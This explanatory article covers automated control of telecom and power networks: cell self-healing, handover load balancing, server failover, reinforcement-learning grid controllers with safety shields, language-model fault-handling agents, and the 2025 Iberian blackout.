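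An earlier draft, 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Self-healing concepts and requirements* (2010), applies this loop to a failed cell. An alarm, or a performance measurement that crosses a threshold, indicates the failure. The program first tries to restart the cell or switch to spare hardware. If that does not work, it saves the neighbouring cells' settings, then changes them so that those cells cover the gap. Once the failed cell recovers, the program restores the old settings. Operators can limit the number and duration of attempts and list cells that the program must leave alone.

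The neighbours can extend their coverage by transmitting with more power or by tilting their antennas less steeply towards the ground, according to *Self-Healing*, a book chapter on mobile networks. On flat ground, the centre of a beam from an antenna at height *h*, tilted down by an angle *θ*, lands at a distance of *h* / tan *θ*. For an antenna 30 metres up, reducing the tilt from 6 to 3 degrees moves that point from about 285 to 570 metres away.

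When the neighbour widens its coverage, it gains users at the far edge of its range, where the signal is weak and each megabyte takes more airtime, so it may serve its original users less well. If it was already busy, compensation can turn a gap in coverage into poor service across a much larger area. The stronger signal can also interfere with cells further out, which 3G4G, a training site on mobile technology, marks as affected even though the program has not changed their settings.

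Compensation can also start from a wrong diagnosis. A faulty cell may keep transmitting but accept no connections and raise no alarm. If neighbouring cells raise their power to compensate, they add to the interference, so the program should first stop the faulty cell from transmitting. Fixed rules can handle the whole procedure, but the industry association TM Forum reports a project in which AI agents investigate the fault and start the compensation themselves.

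### Shifting phones between cells

Neighbouring cells can also share load when nothing has failed. A phone measures the signals from nearby cells, and the network moves it to another cell, a step called handover, when

neighbour's signal + neighbour's offset > current cell's signal + current cell's offset + margin.

The offsets are adjustable numbers that make a cell count as stronger or weaker than it is. The margin keeps a phone from switching over a trivial difference. Suppose a phone receives a busy cell at −95 decibels relative to one milliwatt (dBm) and a quiet one at −98 dBm, with a margin of 2 decibels (dB) and no offsets. The phone stays in the busy cell, because the quiet one would have to exceed −93 dBm, the busy cell's signal plus the margin. If a load-balancing program gives the quiet cell an offset of 6 dB, its signal counts as −92 dBm, and the phone moves.

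The phone's signal is now 3 dB weaker, or half the power, but its cell is less crowded. If many phones move at once, the quiet cell fills up and the program may remove the offset. The original cell's signal of −95 then exceeds the threshold of −96, and the phone goes back. A program that reacts strongly to every measurement can repeat this indefinitely, moving the congestion from cell to cell and interrupting connections each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) describes these "ping-pong" handovers as a risk of changing offsets too aggressively.

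A timer can suppress some ping-pong handovers, in which a phone switches back and forth between cells, by requiring a neighbouring cell's signal to stay stronger for a while before the phone moves. But a phone in a moving car may lose its connection if the network waits too long. *Data-Driven Cellular Mobility Management via Bayesian Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two standard simulation settings, neither of which suits every cell. One waits 480 milliseconds and requires a 3 dB advantage, to limit ping-pong. The other waits 40 milliseconds and accepts a neighbour up to 1 dB weaker, to limit failed handovers.

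Operators already use rule-based programs to tune these offsets and reduce failed handovers, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025). A load-balancing program may change the same offsets for a different purpose, so the two programs can undo each other's changes. In *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2025), the European telecommunications standards body ETSI asks manufacturers to minimise such conflicts and warns that different manufacturers' methods can produce ping-pong effects. 3GPP lets operators limit how far a load-balancing program may change handover settings, but the two programs can still work against each other within those limits.

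### Health checks and failover

The core of a mobile network and the services that customers reach through it run largely on groups of servers. A load balancer distributes requests among them and regularly checks whether each one is working properly. If a server fails several checks in a row, the load balancer sends that server's share of requests to the others. This automatic transfer is called failover, and operators also use it between whole data centres.

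AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes three kinds of check. A liveness check tests whether the server responds at all, a local check tests whether its own software and disks work, and a dependency check tests whether it can reach other systems, such as a database. Dependency checks find more faults, but they can make every server look faulty at once when the problem is elsewhere. AWS warns that this risk is greatest when the check includes a system the server could manage without.

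The software company Cloudsoft describes a case in which a database slowed down under heavy load. The servers' health checks needed an answer from the database, so they timed out and the load balancer took the servers out of service. The website went down completely for a few minutes. With no requests arriving, the database recovered, the servers passed their checks, the users came back and the cycle began again. The operator had set its alerts to page staff only after 15 minutes of downtime, and each cycle was shorter than that, so nobody was paged.

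Failover can also cause overload without a shared database. Suppose five servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 350, or 70 each. If one fails, the other four receive 87.5 each. If a second fails, the remaining three receive about 117 each, slow down and start to fail their health checks. The load balancer then removes servers that are only overloaded, which leaves more work for the rest. Some systems therefore "fail open", which means they go back to using every server if all of them look unhealthy, as Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* notes. This helps when the checks are wrong, but it sends users to broken servers if the servers really have failed.

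A check that is too shallow, by contrast, can miss a broken server. Many load balancers send each new request to the server with the fewest requests in progress. A broken server that returns errors immediately always has few in progress, so it can receive more traffic than the healthy ones, as Cui explains in a summary of Amazon's engineering advice.

Mobile core functions are harder to replace when they fail because they keep a record of each connected phone. If the backup has a current copy of these records, customers may notice nothing. Otherwise the phones have to register again. If a million phones do this at once and the backup can process 5,000 a second, the last one waits 200 seconds, even if no phone repeats its request.

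### Absorbing peaks

When demand exceeds capacity, admission control refuses some new requests to protect those already in progress. Suppose a cell has room for 100 voice calls and 120 people try to call. If the cell shares its capacity equally, each caller gets about 83% of what a call needs, and all 120 conversations may break up. With admission control, 100 calls work normally and 20 people hear a busy signal.

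Servers can apply the same principle to the length of a queue. If a server completes 100 requests a second and users give up after 10 seconds, any request that joins a queue of more than 1,000 will be abandoned before the server reaches it. The server should refuse new requests well before that point. After its October 2025 disruption, AWS planned to limit incoming work in one of its systems based on queue length (InfoQ, 2025). If the limit is too low, the server refuses work it could have handled. And if refused devices immediately try again, handling the refusals can use up the capacity that admission control was meant to protect.

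A mobile network can hold back ordinary calls and data while still admitting emergency calls. Base stations broadcast a restriction that makes ordinary phones wait, and operators can reserve some capacity for priority users. Priority stops helping once priority traffic alone exceeds what the network can carry, or if the core network cannot connect the call. If a cell keeps transmitting after its core has failed, phones may stay attached to it instead of placing emergency calls through another operator's network.

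An emergency call also has to reach someone who can answer it. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2020), a notice from the FCC, the US communications regulator, recommends that operators try a local emergency call centre's administrative phone lines, and then a national call centre, if the main and secondary routes to the local centre are both unavailable. It also recommends checking that supposedly separate circuits do not share a single point of failure, since a backup route in the same cable duct as the main one would fail along with it.

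Automatic scaling adds servers when load rises and removes them when it falls. A common rule multiplies the current number of servers by the ratio of measured load to target load. If ten servers run at 90% and the target is 60%, the rule raises the number to 15. New servers take time to start, so scaling handles a gradual evening peak better than a sudden surge. It also cannot add radio spectrum to a crowded cell.

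The rule fails when the servers are not the bottleneck. If they are waiting for an overloaded database, extra servers only send it more requests. If requests fail quickly, the servers' measured load may drop, and the program may remove servers during the peak. Scaling also depends on the systems that start new servers. During the AWS disruption of October 2025, new server launches failed for about eight hours in the Northern Virginia region, so customers there could not rely on scaling to add capacity.

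## Learned controllers and AI agents in network control

Engineers wrote the rules or equations behind most of the controllers described so far. Researchers are now training controllers that develop their own responses, and some telecommunication operators let agents built on language models investigate faults and start repairs. Much of the research on power grids concerns topology control, which relieves overloaded lines by changing how lines, generators and customers are connected.

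### Topology control as a learning problem

An operator can relieve an overloaded line by paying one generator to produce less and another to produce more. Rerouting power by switching circuit breakers is cheaper because the grid already has the breakers, and they can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026).

A controller can disconnect a line or split a substation. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. Many substations have two busbars that are normally connected to each other. Splitting the substation disconnects them, and the controller chooses which equipment connects to each one.

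Suppose two generators at one substation produce 80 and 70 MW, and two lines, each with a limit of 90 MW, carry the combined 150 MW to a city. The first line has half the impedance of the second, so it takes 100 MW and overloads, while the second takes 50 MW. Disconnecting either line would put all 150 MW on the other. But if the controller splits the substation so that each generator feeds its own line, the lines carry 80 and 70 MW, which is within their limits, and neither generator has to change its output.

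Reinforcement learning trains a program to make such choices by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the program receives the state of the grid, mainly the load on each line as a share of its limit. It picks an action, such as splitting a substation or doing nothing, and the simulator calculates the new flows. The program also receives a reward, for example one point for each step the grid keeps running and none once it fails. Over many simulated days, the program learns which actions tend to earn the most reward in each state.

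The difficulty is the number of possible actions. If *n* pieces of equipment can each connect to either of two busbars, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> arrangements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, which leaves 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, or 512 for a substation with ten connections. These numbers multiply across substations. For a test grid with 118 substations, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit of 2<sup>532</sup> configurations. The exponent counts both ends of 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 loads and 7 storage units.

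Most controllers therefore change one substation or line at a time, but they still have to plan sequences of changes. Even a small grid with 14 substations offers 203 actions, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026). That makes about 345 billion possible sequences of five actions.

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, made this a standard research problem. Contestants submitted programs to keep a simulated grid running. One of the successful programs in 2019 did nothing until a line's load passed a warning level, and later programs copied this rule. A program that searched several moves ahead won in 2022. Programs that used no reinforcement learning also took several top-three places. The competitions' simulator, Grid2Op, is still widely used, and the three 2026 controllers described next all ran in it.

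### Narrowing the choice with predicted risk

The controller in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) discards most actions before choosing one. It does nothing until the load on the busiest line passes a threshold. A neural network then estimates how heavily loaded the busiest line would be one step after each permitted action. The controller keeps the actions with the lowest estimates, either 64 or 512 of them depending on the grid.

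The same estimates also influence the final choice. Each remaining action gets a weight proportional to

exp(−predicted load / *τ*),

where *τ* sets how strongly the weights favour low risk. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. Suppose three actions have predicted loads of 85%, 95% and 105%, and *τ* is 0.1. Their weights are then about 67%, 24% and 9%. The controller combines these weights with the preferences of a second network, which reinforcement learning has trained. If the second network prefers the middle action twice as strongly as the others, and both networks count equally, the probabilities become about 53%, 39% and 7%.

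Dogoulis and Cordy tested the controller on three grids. Each test covered five simulated weeks that were not in the controller's training data, and each week had 2,017 five-minute steps.

| Substations in the grid | Possible actions | Actions kept | Average steps survived, ordinary learned controller | Average steps survived, with risk estimates | Reward compared with the strongest alternative |
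|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 209 | 64 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 100% |
| 36 | 66,978 | 512 | 1,391 | 1,774 | 95% |
| 118 | 73,357 | 512 | 113 | 435 | 62% |

The risk estimates helped the controller on every grid, but on the largest one it still lasted an average of only about 36 hours of a simulated week. The test was harsh because a simulated attacker could disconnect up to three lines at once, and the controller took only one action at a time although the rules allowed three. A specialised controller adapted from the winner of the 2023 competition lasted about 60 hours.

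Dogoulis and Cordy emphasise speed. On the middle grid, their controller needed less than a millisecond per step, while a program that simulated every action needed 184 milliseconds. The difference matters little when a step lasts five minutes, although it could matter on a much larger grid or in a program that simulates many steps ahead. A stronger argument for their method is that it can be moved to a new grid more easily, because engineers would have to rebuild the specialised controller's list of actions for each grid, which takes a lot of computation.

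Shortlisting also adds a risk, because the rest of the controller can't choose a good action if the first network mistakenly leaves it off the list.

### Searching several moves ahead

Zetto and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their controller starts a search when a line's load exceeds 98% of its limit. It simulates an action, follows the grid until the next overload, and simulates another action there, building a tree of possible futures. It runs up to 250 simulations per step, then favours the first action on the branch where the grid lasted longest.

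To decide which branch to explore next, the program gives each action a score:

average reward so far + *c* × network's preference × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action).

The second term shrinks as the program tries an action more often, so the search also explores actions it has barely tried. The constant *c* sets how much it explores.

On the grid with 14 substations, the best version kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a simulated four-week period. The figure was 10.5% with no control actions and 91.8% for the best controller without a tree search. These are the best averages each method reached during training, so a finished controller might do slightly worse. The method with tree search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the next-best method.

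The controller did better with a reward that counted only survival than with rewards that also considered efficiency or spare capacity. It learned faster when it observed only line loads than when it had full measurements, including voltages. A version that searched without its neural network's guidance did almost as well as the guided versions and needed less training. Much of the controller's skill may therefore come from the simulator and the search rather than the trained network.

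All versions of the search relied on rules that engineers had added. The controller stayed inactive below the 98% threshold, reconnected lines after a waiting period, and returned the grid to its normal layout when the highest load fell below 75%. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is "not sufficient". This is plausible, since their simplest learned controller for topology survived only 40% of the period. But they report no run of the search without the rules, so their results don't show how much the rules contributed.

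### Blocking unsafe actions with a runtime shield

A runtime shield is a separate program that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks it if it predicts a violated limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines such a shield with a learned controller that works on two levels: a trained policy picks the change it wants, and a lower level carries it out. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, it blocks the action and the controller does nothing. (The 98% limit comes from the paper's appendix. The main text uses 100% and describes a search for the closest safe alternative.)

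Malik tested the controllers on the small grid after deliberately disconnecting a line, in 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Average blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single-level, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The single-level controller lasted three times as long with the shield, but the average peak load was still 114%, far above the shield's limit. A shield can block a harmful action, but after one line fails, others can overload even if the controller does nothing. These results contradict Malik's description of the shield as enforcing safety regardless of the quality of the learned policy.

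The two-level controller did much better, but its shield blocked only about one action in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Running the two-level controller without its shield would have settled the question, but Malik didn't do that in this test.

Malik also tested the controllers on a larger grid without retraining them. Every version survived all 200 steps, including the single-level controller with no shield, so the test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents failures. The shield lowered the two-level controller's average peak load from 98% to 87%, but the single-level controller averaged 88% without a shield.

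### What one step of simulation misses

Some dangerous actions pass a one-step check because their effects come later. In the substation example, splitting the busbars puts 80 MW on a line with a limit of 90 MW. Suppose the generator feeding the line is a wind farm whose output rises by 2 MW every five minutes. The shield predicts a load of 82 MW at the next step, 91% of the limit, and allows the split. Half an hour after the split, the line is overloaded at 92 MW. The controller may then have to wait to switch the same substation again, because Grid2Op imposes a cooldown after each change.

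Malik's implementation limits the controller's actions even further, to disconnecting one line or doing nothing, so it cannot reconnect a line that was disconnected earlier. Malik suggests simulating several steps to catch delayed overloads. This would help, but the simulation would then depend on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, which are less reliable further ahead.

The shield also doesn't check whether the grid could survive another failure, a property called N-1 security. After the split, losing the first line would cut off the whole 80 MW generator, even though both lines are within their limits before the failure. Checking for N-1 security requires a separate simulation for every line or generator that might fail. Dorfer and colleagues included this kind of analysis in a demonstration where software suggested switching plans to control-room staff, who made the final decision.

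The shield can also miss voltage problems, because it measures only how heavily the lines are loaded. A lightly loaded line meets the 98% limit but can produce reactive power and push the voltage up. A check on line loads alone would not have detected the rising voltage behind the 2025 Iberian blackout. Adding voltage limits should be fairly easy, since Grid2Op already calculates voltages.

What happens during the switching itself would be harder to account for. The shield compares one steady state with the next, but a real grid has to pass through a transition between them, which Han and colleagues treat as a separate control problem. The critical part of the Iberian blackout lasted only 24 seconds, so all of it could fall within one five-minute step.

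Finally, the shield can be wrong about the present state of the grid. In Malik's tests, the shield used the simulator's own model, so it had the right equations. An operator's fast model of a real grid would always be approximate. If the shield predicts that a line will be at 97% of its limit but the true flow is 5% higher, the line will be at about 102%. False measurements are a greater problem, because the policy and the shield may both rely on them and make the same mistake. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports that experiments at the university's power-system security laboratory have shown that manipulated data can fool AI systems.

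### Language-model agents in telecommunication networks

A single cut cable can trigger alarms in the transport network and at every radio site that depends on it. Someone has to work out which alarm points to the cause. Language-model agents can plan this diagnosis and use other software to carry it out.

TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value* describes a project that handles network faults from alarm to repair. The equipment maker Huawei led it with the operators Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in Indonesia, Vodafone Turkey, China Mobile and Telenor. When a fault occurs, a coordinating program starts an agent that queries a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to find the root cause. Several agents then use a language model to write a repair plan. The coordinator carries out the plan without waiting for approval, but staff can trace each action. For example, it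 can start the procedure that makes neighbouring cells cover for a failed one.

The agents decide what has gone wrong and which existing procedure to start, and that procedure changes the cells' settings. This limits the damage a wrong decision can do, because the agents don't invent new antenna settings. They can still misdiagnose a fault and start a procedure that isn't needed, such as compensating for a cell that is still transmitting.

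Indosat uses the system on its live network, where it resolves nearly 40% of alarms and incidents without human intervention. The company also reports that its operations centre is 20% more efficient and that repairs take 15% less time on average. TM Forum puts the savings at about $2 million a year.

These are the project's own figures. TM Forum doesn't report how often the agents misdiagnosed a fault or made one worse, which matters most for safety. It also doesn't separate routine alarms, which a fixed rule might have cleared, from complicated faults that needed the full investigation. The 40% figure therefore shows that the operator trusts the system with a lot of work, but not that the agents make fewer mistakes than staff.

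TM Forum's *Full network autonomy through intent management* describes a second project, in which agents test their proposed changes in a digital twin before applying them. The system also asks for operational approval. In the Indosat project, the agent uses the twin to diagnose the fault, but TM Forum doesn't mention testing the repair plan there. Testing the plan is the more useful safeguard because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful repair, though the test can miss the harm if the twin is out of date. The second project reports that it resolved 86% of incidents automatically, but it names no live network where this happened.

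### What is in use in late 2026

Telecommunication operators have gone further than transmission grid companies in letting AI act on its own. The table shows the furthest stage each system had publicly reached.

| System | Stage | Who or what makes the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Indosat's fault-handling agents | Live network | The agents, for nearly 40% of alarms and incidents |
| TenneT's GridOptions | Real-world use on part of the Dutch grid | Staff, after the tool suggests a plan |
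| Elia Group's topology optimiser | Under evaluation at two European grid companies | Staff, if they accept a plan |
| AI aids for US control-room staff from a national laboratory and Amazon | Development and laboratory testing | Staff |
| TM Forum's second project | Demonstration | The agents, after approval |
| The three reinforcement learning controllers from 2026 | Simulation only | The controller, in the simulator |

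The tools closest to real use on transmission grids advise people. GridOptions, from the Dutch grid company TenneT, offers switching plans a day in advance. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%, but the tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for use during the day.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that Elia Group's optimiser for transmission network layouts takes less than 15 minutes. Unlike a learned controller, it makes random changes to many layouts, keeps the best ones and repeats the process. It uses simplified equations to search quickly, then checks the results with a full alternating-current calculation. Planning staff at two European companies were evaluating it in May 2026.

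*Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) proposes that engineers calculate a small set of good layouts in advance for different combinations of wind and demand, instead of searching for layouts in real time. This is less flexible, but engineers can study every layout before anyone uses it.

Much of the US government's work on AI for grids falls under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The mission had 297 projects in its first year, in fields ranging from fusion to biology, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The grid projects that the national laboratories have described help people plan or make decisions, and none lets a learned controller switch live transmission lines by itself.

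In the largest of these efforts, nine laboratories aim to build a national AI platform for grid operators. In February 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the nine, said the developers would train the model on control data and past emergencies, and grid operators would then test it (PNNL, 2026).

*Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains* (Medeiros Coad, 2026) describes a plan to use AI to simulate storms that knock out several parts of the grid at once. A grid with 1,000 lines and generators has 1,000 possible single failures, but 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A fast learned model could examine far more of these combinations than a conventional simulation, and engineers could then check the most dangerous ones in detail.

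Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to plan for new loads on the grid, according to the laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind agents are closer to daily operations, but they make recommendations for staff, as Pieper reports.

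In July 2026, PNNL also announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools for emergencies in its laboratory control centre. PNNL warns that language models can give false answers because they predict likely words. The partners therefore plan to use systems that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics. PNNL argues that staff need such help partly because data centres can change their power demand within tens of milliseconds. Better advice may help staff prepare for these changes or deal with the consequences, but only automatic controllers can respond that quickly.

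## Cascades inside the power grid

When a line disconnects, its power moves to the remaining lines. Suppose four identical lines run from a group of power stations to a city, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 60 MW and one disconnects, the other three carry 80 MW each, and the city keeps its supply. If each carries 80 MW, losing one puts about 107 MW on each of the other three. Unless somebody reduces the flow, a second line eventually disconnects, leaving 160 MW on each of the last two, and when one of those disconnects, the full 320 MW moves to the last line.

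The grid can lose one of its four lines without overloading the others only if each line carries no more than 75 MW, because the remaining three can carry at most 100 MW each. Customers see no difference when the load passes that point, and all four lines are still well below their limits. Even at 60 MW per line, N-1 security covers only the first loss. If a second line failed before staff had adjusted the grid, the remaining two would each have to carry 120 MW, which is above their limit.

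Later failures in the chain also leave staff less time to respond. At 107 MW, they may have many minutes to reduce generation at one end and demand at the other. At 160 MW, they have far less time, and some relays respond to a current that high as if it were a short circuit.

### Estimating how far a chain will run

A real grid has too many lines for anyone to work through every chain by hand, so researchers also use a much simpler branching model. Suppose each failure causes *r* further failures on average. The first failure then causes *r* others, those cause *r*² between them, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

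1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

The average chain has two failures when *r* is 0.5, five when it is 0.8, and ten when it is 0.9. A small reduction in *r* therefore prevents the most failures when *r* is close to 1. When *r* is 1 or more, the average has no finite value, and a chain can continue until every component has failed.

Chain lengths vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of rare events) with a mean of 0.8, about 45% of chains stop at the first failure and about 79% stop by the fifth. A few very long chains raise the average to five, so a grid can go years without a large cascade and still be at risk of one.

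The model leaves out most of the physics. It treats *r* as fixed, but in the four-line example the first failure causes no others at 60 MW per line and causes all three other lines to fail at 80 MW. It also treats each failure as an independent source of new ones, although two failures that would be harmless separately can together overload a third line. Because it doesn't include the grid's layout or the timing of failures, it can't show which line to reinforce or how long staff have to respond.

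It also usually counts only one kind of failure. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) points out that real blackouts combine line outages, disconnected customers and isolated parts of the network. The paper tracks all three together, replacing the single *r* with a set of numbers, one for each way that one kind of failure can lead to another. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), which uses outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration in the United States, defends simple models by arguing that a rough estimate of cascading is better than none when a detailed calculation isn't feasible. Such estimates are reasonable for comparing risks across a whole grid, but they don't help explain a particular blackout. The largest recent blackout in Europe did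 not spread through overloaded lines.

### How calming the Iberian grid raised its voltage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. According to ENTSO-E's final report of March 2026, it was the first blackout on the European grid driven by excess voltage. The expert panel found no single root cause.

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and frequency swing back and forth between parts of the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the report, describes two episodes. From 12:03 to 12:08, a converter in southern Spain drove an oscillation that repeated about every 1.6 seconds. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against one another about every five seconds. Control-room staff in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting transmission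 lines inside the country. The oscillations died down, but both measures raised the voltage.

Reducing exports and reconnecting lines raised the voltage because a high-voltage line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Whenever it is live, it produces reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its voltage, and it absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. For example, a line that always produces 60 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) and absorbs 80 MVAr at full load takes a net 20 MVAr from the grid when fully loaded. At half the current, it absorbs only 20 MVAr, so it adds a net 40 MVAr to the grid and pushes the voltage up. Reducing exports lowered the current in Spain's lines, and each reconnected line was another source of reactive power.

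The voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so staff also raised it by disconnecting some of the shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service.

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid had settled below 420 kV, the usual European limit, so there did not appear to be an emergency. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the operators' calculations had shown that the grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning.

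### From the first trip to the blackout

The weak point was how Spain's renewable plants handled reactive power. Most ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it produces. If it cuts its output, it also absorbs less reactive power, even if the grid needs it to absorb more.

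Much depended on these plants. Just before the final rise, those in the south of Spain were absorbing 2,300 MVAr, while conventional units absorbed only 74 MVAr, according to figures from the final report cited in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025).

Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At a power factor of 0.98, that alone would reduce their absorption of reactive power by about 100 MVAr. Smaller wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected, removing another 208 MW. The local distribution grids drew 317 MW more from the transmission grid, partly because rooftop solar panels were disconnecting due to high voltage. Near Granada the voltage rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute. The panel's static simulations reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of that rise, so the known causes don't yet explain all of it.

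Then the large disconnections began.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
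| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The Granada trip disconnected generation equal to only about 1.4% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain went on to lose. But the plants behind that transformer had also been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power.

When the relay tripped, the 400 kV grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV, still inside the usual European range. The relay responded, with no delay, to the voltage on the other side of the transformer, which the transformer's fixed setting had made higher relative to its normal value.

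### Why each disconnection raised the voltage further

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power. The two groups of plants near Badajoz had been absorbing 165 and 37 MVAr, so together with Granada, the disconnections in the first two rows of the table removed 367 MVAr of absorption. The lines that had carried the plants' power also absorbed less reactive power once that power stopped flowing, while they went on producing it. Both changes raised the voltage, which made the lines produce still more reactive power, about 10% more for a 5% rise in voltage. The rising voltage brought the next plant closer to the threshold of its own relay.

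Albustami and Taha tested this explanation in a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes and 26 protected renewable plants. They reproduced the sequence and then reran it with one change at a time.

| Change to the simulated grid | Renewable plants that tripped before the area separated | Time from the first plant trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4.1 seconds |
| Relays wait 50 milliseconds | 26 | 2.3 seconds |
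| Reactive absorption continues after a plant trips | 6 | 40 seconds |
| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | No plant trip, but the area separated after 84 seconds and survived |
| Plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage | 0 | The area did not separate |

The third row most directly tests what spread the cascade. Tripped plants stopped generating but kept absorbing reactive power, and the rapid chain ended after five plants. In this model, therefore, the cascade spread from plant to plant because tripped plants stopped absorbing reactive power.

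The model differs from the Iberian grid. It did not collapse with the original data, so Albustami and Taha gave it a surplus of reactive power, weakened its links to the outside and placed the most exposed plant just below its relay's threshold. Voltage then rose more slowly in the model than it had in Spain, and plants subsequently tripped faster. The results are good evidence for the mechanism, but only weak evidence about exactly which change would have prevented the collapse in Spain.

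### How a voltage problem became a frequency problem

Excess voltage is usually a local problem. The paper *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that abnormal voltages stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance that followed spread across the continental grid.

The link between the two was the lost generation. Generators across continental Europe turn in step, and the power that flows between two regions depends on the angle by which one runs ahead of the other. In a simplified form,

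power = maximum × sin(angle).

When Spain lost generation, its remaining generators fell behind those in France, and the wider phase angle between them drew more power into Spain. That normally pulls the two regions back together. Beyond 90 degrees, however, a wider angle carries less power, so the pull weakens and the two sides slip out of step, or lose synchronism.

The panel also simulated the blackout with more inertia, and Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism, according to Power Magazine. This counts against the popular explanation that renewable generation had left the grid with too little spinning mass.

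The link to Morocco disconnected when the frequency fell too low, and relays that detect a loss of synchronism opened the lines to France. This removed Spain's last outside support, but it was the right response for the rest of Europe. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* points out that protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from spreading further into the continent. A small area of southern France briefly lost supply.

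An automatic setting can stay in force after the conditions that justified it have changed, as happened with the direct-current link. Staff had set it to hold its power constant, and it kept exporting from Spain while the country was running out of generation. The blackout was complete by 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation.

### What load shedding could and could not do

Relays began disconnecting customers as the frequency fell. ENTSO-E concludes that this could not stop the collapse because of its "overvoltage nature". Cutting demand was the correct response to the falling frequency, but the grid also had too much reactive power, and lines absorb less of it when they carry less power.

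The final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, found that the load-shedding scheme operated correctly on the transmission grid and that overvoltages were widespread both before and during the disconnections. Load shedding therefore did not start the problem, but it may have made it worse. The Spanish government's earlier findings, which WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reproduces, were more definite, stating that load shedding "may have even contributed" to the voltage rise by unloading the lines further.

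In Albustami and Taha's simulation, relays disconnected 6,600 MW of demand within half a second, and the voltage at the plants rose to as much as 31% above normal. The last ten renewable plants tripped, and overvoltage then tripped eight conventional generators. This makes the government's suggestion physically plausible, though the size of the effect in the model can't be applied to Spain. By the time load shedding started on 28 April, Spain had already lost about 2,000 MW in the three large disconnections and was falling out of step, so the shedding contributed late, if at all.

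### Relays that acted too soon

The clearest fault in the automation was the settings of the relays that disconnected generators. ENTSO-E found that many of these settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not fit the grid's needs. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the requirements. Some relays acted instantly, when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass, and some measured the voltage far from the plant's connection to the grid.

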